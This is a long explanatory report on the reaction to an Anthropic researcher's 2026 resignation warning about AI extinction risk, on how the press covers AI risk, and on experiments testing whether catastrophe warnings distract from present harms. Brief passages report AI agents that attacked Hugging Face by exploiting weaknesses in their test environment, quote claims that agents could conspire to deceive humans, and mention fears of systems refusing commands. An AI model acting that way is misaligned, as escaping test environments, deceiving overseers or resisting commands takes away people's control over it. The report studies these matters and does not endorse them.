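Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." On Sunday Altman added that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* also listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters, and the investor David Sacks as one of those who questioned Amodei's motives.

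Trump responded in a series of posts on Monday 14 September. He called AI taking over the world a "HOAX", alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and argued that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Jensen Huang took a call from the president during a podcast interview that day, and that the two agreed there was too much alarm. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies depend on.

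There is little evidence that each event in these seven days caused the next. Amodei's essay never names Coxon. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing a slower pace for weeks, and Trump had answered questions about AI safety on 4 September by talking about the race with China. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) presents Trump's posts as a reply to Amodei, Altman and Musk, and does not mention Coxon.

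The thread had a clearer effect on interviewers. Anderson Cooper asked Amodei directly about Coxon's warning in a CNN interview that weekend, and Amodei replied, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

### How people received Amodei's essay

The agreement between rivals made headlines but committed them to little. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Amodei repeated Coxon's diagnosis but promised only one step that Anthropic would take alone, letting outsiders watch. Independent evaluators could make a later promise to slow down much easier to check, but they do not slow anything themselves.

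International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* rightly disclosed, in covering Musk's endorsement, that Anthropic is a major customer for his data-centre capacity. The business tie doesn't make Musk insincere, especially since he had signed the call for a pause in 2023. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

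Some critics accepted that the race was dangerous but objected to the person proposing the remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI riskier, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf also noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to go public. Amodei's plan calls on governments to require evaluators, but companies would negotiate much of the second step among themselves, so Karpf's question is fair even if Amodei's motives are good.

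The White House raised two conflicting objections. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse", implying that they expected to gain from it. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. Neither objection bears on whether a swarm of agents could do what Amodei feared.

### Checking the coverage

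Most reports quoted the thread accurately. The mistakes were in the surrounding details, and some changed what readers would have understood. The AP's first story, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026), ran on the PBS website. NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* and International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quoted the posts at length.

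| Report | Coxon's time at Anthropic | Hubinger's 10% | No extinction risk from current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Vima (the Journal's article) | Joined in 2026, after OpenAI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Nolan, 9 September | Three years across both companies | His own view, within a decade | Not mentioned |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, 9 September | Three years across both | His own view, within a decade | Not mentioned |
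| Huamani, 9 September | Three years across both | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Axios, 9 September | Four months | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Lichtenberg, 10 September | Not given | His own view, within a decade | Not mentioned |
| NDTV | "A three-year stint" | His own view, within a decade | Kept, in Hubinger's words |
| International Business Times | Three years across both | His own view, within a decade | Kept, from both men |

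NDTV wrongly reported in its opening sentence that Coxon left Anthropic "after a three-year stint", although he mentioned both companies in his first post, which NDTV quoted just below. He had been at Anthropic for four months. The difference matters because he was describing what Anthropic's staff believe and say in private. Four months is long enough to hear many conversations, but a reader would reasonably give more weight to three years.

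Axios got the four months right but called Coxon a "whistleblower" in the headline. A whistleblower usually exposes wrongdoing, but Coxon told Axios in the same interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He said he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to.

Huamani wrote that the posts "reached more than 100 million people", and Lichtenberg wrote of "over 100 million accounts". Both figures were counts of views. X counts repeat views by the same person, so the number of people was certainly smaller, but nobody outside X knows by how much. Nolan also dated the thread to Monday instead of Tuesday, a harmless error.

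Reporters handled Hubinger's striking estimate better than might be expected. All five reports in the table that used it made clear that it was his personal view. Infobae's article on the essay was looser. It said an Anthropic safety chief put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10%, with no time limit. Nolan compared the estimate with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of AI. Although the numbers are similar, Hubinger's estimate is considerably more pessimistic because it covers ten years, while the survey question had no deadline.

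Some outlets merged his deadline with Coxon's. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which is about four years away. TRT Haber changed the deadline to ten years, and NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) changed it to "within the next decade".

The most serious omission concerned current models. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," Coxon told CNN, and he said the worst today's systems could do was hack into something and perhaps damage infrastructure. His warning extrapolated to systems that might exist in one to three years. Hubinger also called the risk from present models low. Nolan's article appeared on Wednesday morning and the Journal's probably earlier, so they could hardly have included Coxon's later television remarks. Lichtenberg wrote a day afterwards and could have included them.

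Axios ended its story by saying that Coxon and others were warning that "what they saw could end humanity as we know it", but Coxon thought the systems he had seen could not. The celebrity site TMZ was more careful. The summary of its *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) tells readers that they don't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet." CBS News' headline, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026), also places the danger in the future by using the word "grow".

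Amodei's account of the resignation also deserved checking against Coxon's first post. Amodei told CNN that Coxon "wasn't calling out us" and was criticising the whole industry for moving too fast. Coxon did speak warmly of Amodei on NBC, and he blamed the race more than the people in it. But he wrote in that post, "Neither company is acting responsibly", and Anthropic was one of the two. NDTV Profit printed the post and Amodei's remark in the same article without pointing out the conflict.

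### What readers did not get

Few reports explained why anyone would expect AI to kill people, but Coxon gave part of the argument on television. He told NBC's viewers that an AI able to improve itself could do so a thousand times in a row, faster each time. Most of the researchers at Asilomar had doubted this idea, known as an intelligence explosion. On CNN he said that software might affect the physical world by sending emails or controlling laboratory robots, and suggested that a capable enough system could build biological weapons.

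The argument depends on several assumptions. Each round of improvement has to make the next one easier, though limits on computing power or the speed of experiments might prevent that. Safety research has to fall behind. The system also needs some reason to harm people, and the coverage most often skipped this assumption. The Journal reported Coxon's fear that self-improving systems would refuse commands, but didn't explain how refusal would lead to extinction. Bostrom had tried to explain that link with his account of instrumental goals, which the New Yorker covered in 2015. CBS News did publish a separate explainer on 9 September about why some experts worry.

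None of the first six reports in the table quotes an AI researcher who thinks Coxon is wrong. Nolan's survey figures came closest to showing the range of opinion, since the typical respondent put the overall chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5%. Coxon's supporters all worked on safety at one company, and people who choose that work are probably more worried than their colleagues elsewhere. The early stories left out researchers like Yann LeCun, so the best-known dissent came from Trump, Vance and Huang, and readers could easily have concluded that only politicians and chip sellers had doubts.

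Most of the early reports mentioned the July incidents, but rarely in enough detail for readers to judge them. Axios referred only to "recent cyber incidents". The reported number of AI systems involved ranged from "two OpenAI models" in Lichtenberg to "a handful" in The Philadelphia Inquirer and a "swarm" in Amodei's essay. These descriptions may be compatible, because one model can run as many agents at once, but readers could not have worked that out from a single article.

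The AP's description of the agents became more dramatic during 14 September. In the version last updated at midday, the AP wrote that the hacks showed agents "could be working to deceive humans", and in the later one that agents "can conspire" to do so. Business Today was more careful, writing that the agents were not necessarily trying to escape in a human sense. They had found weaknesses in the test environment and used them to pursue their objectives.

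### Why earlier departures stayed smaller

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and his post had roughly 1 million views after 48 hours. According to figures Lichtenberg collected, Coxon drew at least 16 times as many views as Leike and about 100 times as many as Sharma. Daniel Kokotajlo also left OpenAI in 2024, after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He became known mainly through press interviews and an open letter from current and former employees, so there is no single post to compare.

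Coxon had less seniority than Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, but he had more support from people still inside. Coxon also told readers that they might die, whereas Leike's complaint was about one company's priorities and could be read as an office dispute.

Lichtenberg credits the timing. Opposition to data centres was barely a national issue in 2024, but by September 2026 a Reuters/Ipsos survey found 64% of respondents against building them rapidly. Politicians from both parties also responded, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". However, some of the political response, including Sanders's bill, came before the thread.

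Anger about data centres can't be the whole explanation. By Lichtenberg's own account, public opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned, yet Sharma's warning got almost no attention. Between that resignation and Coxon's, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand insiders asked for a way to slow down, and OpenAI's chief scientist said nobody was prepared. These events gave strangers a new reason to take Coxon seriously.

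Luck may account for much of the rest. Lichtenberg also describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more people hear it. An early boost from a few large accounts can start one. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 115 million views are not evidence that Coxon was more right than Sharma.

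## Who is quoted in news about AI, and which risks are covered

Six early reports of Jacob Coxon's resignation quoted no AI researcher who thought he was wrong. A few articles from one week can't show whether that is typical of news about AI. To find out, researchers use content analysis, which means counting who is quoted, and about what, across hundreds or thousands of articles. The latest of the large counts below covers January to June 2026, so they all describe coverage from before the resignation.

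### How a content analysis works

Researchers first decide which kinds of articles to study, then collect a sample, usually by searching a news database for certain words. They write a codebook, a set of rules for classifying what they read. One rule might define a company source as anybody who works for a business, and another might cover how to classify a professor who also advises one. Coders then read the articles and apply the rules.

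If the rules are clear, two people working separately should reach the same answers. Many researchers check this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often coders disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles from three US newspapers. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was generally above 0.8, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For example, if two coders disagree about 10% of articles when random labels would have made them disagree about 50%, alpha is 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 0.8.

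Few teams can read 40,000 articles this way, so many now use a language model and check a sample of its labels by hand. They usually report an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of relevant items that the model found) with precision (the share of its labels that were right). A model can score poorly even with a codebook that people apply consistently. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), two people sorted 1,060 descriptions of harm and agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.97. OpenAI's GPT-4o then sorted the same descriptions and averaged an F1 of only 0.60. The researchers kept the six categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the relevant items. In some of those, more than a third of its labels still differed from the human ones, although many were plausible alternatives.

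Content analysis can't show whether coverage is proportionate, because that depends on how large the risks really are, and it doesn't measure effects on readers. Many studies count a passing mention the same as a long investigation. Samples also have gaps. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve the text of only 26% of the articles they had selected, mainly because of paywalls and dead links, so their results reflect free news sites more than newspapers that charge.

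### How search terms change the result

A newspaper might publish 1,000 articles containing the term "AI" in a year, 30 of which discuss a possible catastrophe. A researcher measuring how much of the paper's AI coverage concerns catastrophe could choose the articles in several ways.

| Articles the researcher selects | Number | Catastrophe stories among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention of "AI" | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
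| AI is a main subject | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| "AI" plus "risk", "threat" or "danger" | 150 | 27 | 18% |
| "AI" plus "extinction" | 20 | 16 | 80% |

All four percentages are correct and describe the same newspaper, so someone could cite the 18% as evidence that the press is overreacting, or the 3% as evidence that it is paying too little attention.

Searching for risk words is especially unreliable if nobody reads the results. A researcher who counted all 150 articles in the third row as catastrophe stories would report that they made up 15% of the newspaper's AI coverage, five times the true figure. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) describes a real article that such a search would wrongly catch because it contained both "threat" and "artificial intelligence". The threat came from government action against universities, and AI appeared only because MIT had mentioned its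 "beneficial use".

The same problem affects real samples. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, searched 12 English-language news outlets for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles from January 2022 to September 2024. Only 8,924 of them, about 19%, were centrally about AI, and the rest included articles about Air India.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. Allaham and colleagues report existential risks in 7.2% of the 16,312 articles that described harm from AI, or about 1,180 articles. Those articles make up only 2.8% of the full sample of 42,853 articles about AI, so a writer could accurately report either percentage.

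### Whom reporters quote

People from companies make up a large share of those quoted in AI news. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, by Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, drew on the institute's 2018 study of UK coverage. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined who appeared in The New York Times. It was written for the New Protagonist Network, which studies the technology industry's influence on AI reporting. The newest figures come from CARMA, a firm that measures publicity for companies, whose *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) analysed 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets.

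| Study | Coverage | What the researchers counted | Company voices | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | UK, 2018 study | Individual sources | 33% | Academics, a little over half as many |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers, July 2021–June 2022 | Articles citing each group | 75% | Activists, 4% |
| Barakat | The New York Times, January–March 2024 | People quoted | 67% | All other sectors, 33% |
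| Sanchis | Worldwide, January–June 2026 | Commentators | 55% | Regulators, 22%; academics, 14%; NGOs and think tanks, 3%; unions, 1% |

These percentages can't show a trend, because the researchers counted different things in different places. The 2026 figure adds the 30% for chief executives and the 25% for other senior executives in Sanchis's chart, but the chart doesn't match her summary, which puts chief executives alone at almost half.

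Some of the imbalance is hard to avoid. A reporter covering a product launch or a lawsuit has to quote the company involved, and may do so to challenge it. Barakat also found differences in how the Times presented its sources, which are harder to excuse. Some articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Civil society groups supplied only 3.5% of the people the Times mentioned, and one article attributed warnings about job losses and disinformation to "civil society groups and academics" without naming any. Cade Metz's 2023 article on Geoffrey Hinton had the same weakness, but its unnamed experts were the sceptics.

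The tone of an article tends to match its sources. Vicsek and colleagues looked at whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, counting university researchers who had helped develop it as having one. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71% mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake.

This doesn't prove that the quotations changed the tone, because reporters also choose sources to suit the story. They will phone a product's makers for a story about its usefulness, or its critics for one about harm. Reporters can also disagree with the people they quote. Drawbacks still dominated in 21% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, because the journalists had added criticisms of their own.

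Former employees were already a distinct group of critics before ChatGPT. They appeared in 32 of the 208 articles, and 56% of those articles mainly stressed AI's downsides, compared with 37% of the whole sample. Former employees give reporters inside knowledge, but they still come from the same few companies.

Coverage also depends on a small number of experts and reporters. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) describes an earlier study of 30 years of US and UK coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. It also describes an earlier count of 3,098 articles from four US and UK outlets over 11 years, more than 200 of them written by Metz.

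### Which risks they cover

Allaham and colleagues made the broadest count of risks, using English-language news articles from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Their percentages add up to more than 100% because one article can report several kinds of harm.

| Category | Share of articles reporting harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, election misinformation |
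| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, advice on making weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

The existential category leaves out some catastrophic AI risks. A story about a chatbot helping somebody build a biological weapon would fall under content safety, although some people who warn of catastrophe worry about this. Adding such stories to the existential category would raise the category's share, but present harms would still receive far more coverage.

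Attention to existential risk was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa. Right-leaning outlets reported it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%) and paid less attention to environmental harm. These figures date from well before President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and the political pattern may have changed since.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same researchers, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, compared coverage in the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period. They sorted the harms reported in 12,385 articles into seven broad categories from an MIT database of AI risks. GPT-4o did much better with these categories, with an F1 of 0.90 on 300 examples that the researchers labelled by hand.

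Extinction falls under a broader category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in 20% of the US articles. The category also includes chatbots with weak guardrails, so the 20% is not a measure of extinction stories. Within this category, left-leaning US outlets mostly covered AI's lack of ability and reliability, while right-leaning ones concentrated on dangerous abilities that could cause mass harm or extinction.

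The contrast was even sharper for discrimination and toxic content, which appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning US outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that was skewed against conservatives or showed America's founding fathers as people of colour, while the left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and police who wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. Two newspapers could therefore have the same share of articles in this category while covering very different problems. The right-leaning sample was small, at about 460 articles.

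Present harms still led the coverage in early 2026. Among the risks that Sanchis linked to distrust of AI in the media, job losses made up 20%, misinformation 19%, cybercrime 18%, and AI systems operating beyond meaningful human oversight 13%. AI that helps people make biological, chemical or other dangerous materials made up 1%. Loss of oversight had been the leading risk in CARMA's 2025 analysis. The 2026 count stopped at the end of June, so it doesn't include coverage of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shortly afterwards.

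### The complaint that the press spreads panic

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book about the backlash against social media companies, argued in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that the panic around AI had been "so much more extreme". She asked prominent AI journalists why. One of them, Hutson, answered that people don't see every transformative technology as an existential risk. If AI does pose such a risk, more alarming coverage could be accurate.

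After Coxon resigned, a Los Angeles Times columnist made a similar complaint in *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), writing that nearly every news website and cable show had "taken the doomball and run with it". This is his impression of September's coverage, and it needs a count of that month's articles to support it.

Ryazanov and colleagues provide the best evidence for the complaint. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They used software to label the role of each phrase in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, which let them pick out words about warning, risk or harm. The share of articles with such language rose from 37.7% before the launch to 44.8% after it.

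Two people then read 400 of those sentences, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones. The other's figures were 31% and 67.5%. The share of sentences about vague or very broad threats roughly doubled, to around 30%. These often used phrases like "AI dangers" without explanation, which is fair to criticise.

However, much of the increase came from specific dangers such as fraud and abuse. The later period also included more warnings that reporters had good reason to cover, including the open letter calling for a pause, Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction.

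The number of articles about AI on these sites grew from 132 a month to 842, much faster than the share containing the language of danger. If that share rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, the monthly total of such articles rose from about 50 to about 377. Regular readers could therefore have seen more than seven times as many alarming articles, even though the typical article had changed much less. Weiss-Blatt's impression of a flood and a researcher's finding of a modest shift could both be right.

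Other counts don't fit the complaint well. Extinction came up in only a few of the 208 articles from 2021–22, and existential risks in fewer than 3% of the articles from 27 countries. Even in early 2026, when negative coverage had grown, Sanchis rated 47% of articles positive and 28% negative. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) also found that 47% of articles were positive, in a hand-coded sample of 498 Danish articles. But it covered only AI in companies, so it would have missed most stories about extinction.

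North American coverage is more cautious than coverage elsewhere, but fear of AI may not be the main reason. Piper and Pearman used two language models to classify the tone and moral of each story. They estimated that 33% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13–15% in India, China and the Middle East. The share was higher, at 41%, for North American articles that mentioned AI without being about it. Cautionary morals were 15 percentage points more common in North American AI stories than in those from the other regions, but the gap fell to 5 points after the researchers adjusted for tone.

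They conclude that much of the caution comes from a general habit of negative reporting. In the published prompts, they asked the models how a story represented AI, and they seem to have used the same prompts for articles about other subjects, so their evidence is less direct than it looks. The remaining gap of 5 points could also reflect some concern about AI itself.

### The complaint that the press repeats industry claims

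Nielsen complains that reporters too often let companies decide what AI news is about. In the 2018 UK study, nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Nielsen also cites Canadian research that found the country's technology news tended to be optimistic. In a 2022 newspaper article that Vicsek and colleagues quote, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell urged journalists to hold power to account instead of "falling for the bedazzlement of seemingly magical AI systems". They blamed corporations that gained from misleading people about their products.

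The figures on sources support the part of this complaint about access, but they don't show that reporters believe what companies tell them. Vicsek and colleagues found that few articles in the year before ChatGPT made grand promises about AI, and rather more described it as a disappointment. More than half of all the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings. Extravagant claims often took up only a sentence or two and came from people in the industry who had a stake in the product. Even The Wall Street Journal, the most positive of the three newspapers, ran articles attacking hype.

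Those articles predate the surge of interest in ChatGPT, so they can't settle the question for later years. In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes part of that surge. They found much tension and uncertainty about AI's future, including comparisons with nuclear weapons in all three papers, but also a recurring assumption that AI's impact was unavoidable, whatever it turned out to be.

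Magalhães argues that this assumption served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. A newspaper can criticise every product a company launches and still leave readers thinking that nobody could refuse those products. This version of Gebru's complaint is stronger because it doesn't depend on reporters being gullible, but it is also harder to measure because researchers have to interpret an article's unstated assumptions.

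### When company leaders raise the alarm

The two complaints are compatible if companies do not always offer reassurance. Bode (2026) made both in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, arguing that the technology industry had "convinced the press to hyperventilate" about doomsday. Bode also accused the press of telling people that software had gained human-level awareness, but the main early reports of Coxon's resignation had not claimed this.

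Bode is right that alarm can come from the industry. When Sanchis ranked the ten most prominent AI company leaders of early 2026, Elon Musk had 30% of the group's coverage, Sam Altman 28% and Dario Amodei 17%. All three sell AI and have warned that it could be catastrophic. Amodei's share had been 4% in 2025, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. Sanchis credits the rise to Anthropic's disputes with the US government over military AI and export controls, so Amodei's warnings alone don't explain it. In late September, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for its share sale, had warned prospective investors of "existential risks to humanity", much as its critics do.

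These counts can't show how much of the alarm comes from companies, because Barakat counted speakers without recording which risks they raised, and Allaham and colleagues counted risks without recording who raised them. If 60 out of 100 articles quote executives and 10 mention extinction, executives might be quoted in all 10 of those or in none. To test Bode's claim, researchers would have to record who raised each risk and whether the reporter challenged that speaker or asked anyone else.

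An article that pairs Amodei's warning with Jensen Huang's reassurance would present two opposing views but quote nobody from outside the industry. Quoting another chief executive is unlikely to help readers. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complained in The Irish Times that the coverage had left them "uncomfortably short on answers".

The Los Angeles Times column did include an independent sceptic, Michael Vermeer, who studies security risks at the research organisation Rand. He described predictions of extinction as closer to prophecies than forecasts, because each depends on assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues had examined how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that anyone attempting this would face major obstacles, but they could not rule extinction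 out. The columnist told readers that AI was not poised to extinguish humankind, a more certain claim than Rand's researchers had made.

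## What warnings of catastrophe do to public opinion

A warning that AI could kill everyone might change public opinion in at least four ways. People might come to believe the risk is real, rank AI higher among the issues that matter (its salience), support laws to restrict it, or pay less attention to its present harms. Counts of articles can't show whether any of these effects occurred, and each can occur without the others. A voter could think extinction fairly likely, tell a pollster that governments should ban superintelligence, and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices.

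| Possible effect | What researchers need to measure | Studies that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the risk is real | Estimates of the risk, with and without the warning | Randomised experiments |
| Salience | AI's rank among other issues | Polls that repeat the same question over time |
| Support for policy | Views on a specific law or, better, signatures and letters | Experiments that end with a real action |
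| Less attention to present harms | Individuals' concern about those harms; institutions' coverage, bills and grants | Experiments for individuals; records over several years for institutions |

In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who reads the warning. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference between their answers probably comes from what they read. A before-and-after survey is simpler because everybody reads the warning and answers the same questions twice, but some people will guess which answer the researchers hope for. Polls can track opinion across a whole country for months, but they can't separate the effect of one warning from the effects of everything else in the news.

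### Whether people believe the warnings

Some of the earliest figures come from a campaign group, Existential Risk Observatory. Its *Paper Summary* describes surveys of 500 American and Dutch adults, split into groups of 50 that each read one article or watched one video about AI and extinction. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. On average, 40% of participants also added AI to their list of events that could cause extinction or moved it up the list. The 40% doesn't account for anyone who moved AI down the list, whereas the average estimate reflects changes in both directions.

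Existential Risk Observatory ran a second round with 350 Americans in April 2023. Each of the seven items raised the average estimate, by about 4 to 11 percentage points. Before seeing any of them, 12.3% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction, up from 6.9% in the first round four months earlier. The organization reported this as 178% growth, but the increase is 78%. Neither round had a comparison group, and the organization didn't check whether people still held their new views weeks later.

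A talk at Harvard in March 2026 had a similar effect on an audience that was already worried. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 audience members' answers from before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

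Most of the change came from newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Newcomers also became much more confident in their answers, a large change for one hour with one advocate, even with objections included.

According to the paper, these 89 people chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and one of the two researchers gave it. The results can't be applied to the general public. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed with the 22-word 2023 statement on extinction, compared with 70% of US voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

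### Three experiments on distraction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), with the comparison group that the earlier surveys lacked. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, an online survey platform, and nobody took part twice. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

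Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in style.

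Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi measured perceived capability by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They realised that people might be answering about likelihood and impact at once, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In Study 3 they used all three measures.

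The table gives the effect of reading the catastrophic headlines.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
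| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone.

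Reading about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not reliably lower concern about present harms, and most of the estimates rose slightly. Participants in Study 3 generally thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about the same, which is surprising if they were picturing human extinction.

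The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the threshold. Study 3 did not replicate it. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way in Study 3, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 would probably have shown up. But the studies differed. Half of the people in Study 2 were British, and everyone in it rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them. A small effect on some people is still possible.

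The experiments also have other limits. Five headlines take a minute or two to read, while a regular news reader may see hundreds over several years. Because the control group read nothing, some of the effect could come from reading any news about AI. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could easily express worry about all of them, whereas a voter can't put every issue first. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems. That is more cautious than the paper's title and fits the evidence better.

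### Whether institutions are distracted

Hoes and Gilardi tested individual opinion, so their results can't show whether newsrooms, legislators or funders shift their attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, also distinguishes individual opinion from institutional attention. Space for lead stories is limited, so an editor may have to choose between two concerns that a reader can hold at once.

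*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and checks each against the evidence. It concludes that the argument is largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction.

Events in 2023 mostly fit that conclusion. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is stronger evidence against the conclusion, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. The organisers argued that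 existing bodies were better placed to handle discrimination and misinformation.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had once made the distraction argument, publicly said he had been wrong in response to Hoes and Gilardi's paper. He didn't think the fear about policy had come true either. However, growing attention to present harms doesn't fully refute the argument, because interest in AI as a whole rose sharply after ChatGPT, and present harms might have gained even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. Researchers can't observe what would have happened in 2023 without those warnings. Whether companies talk about extinction to distract people is a separate question, about motive.

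### Why extinction may not move people to act

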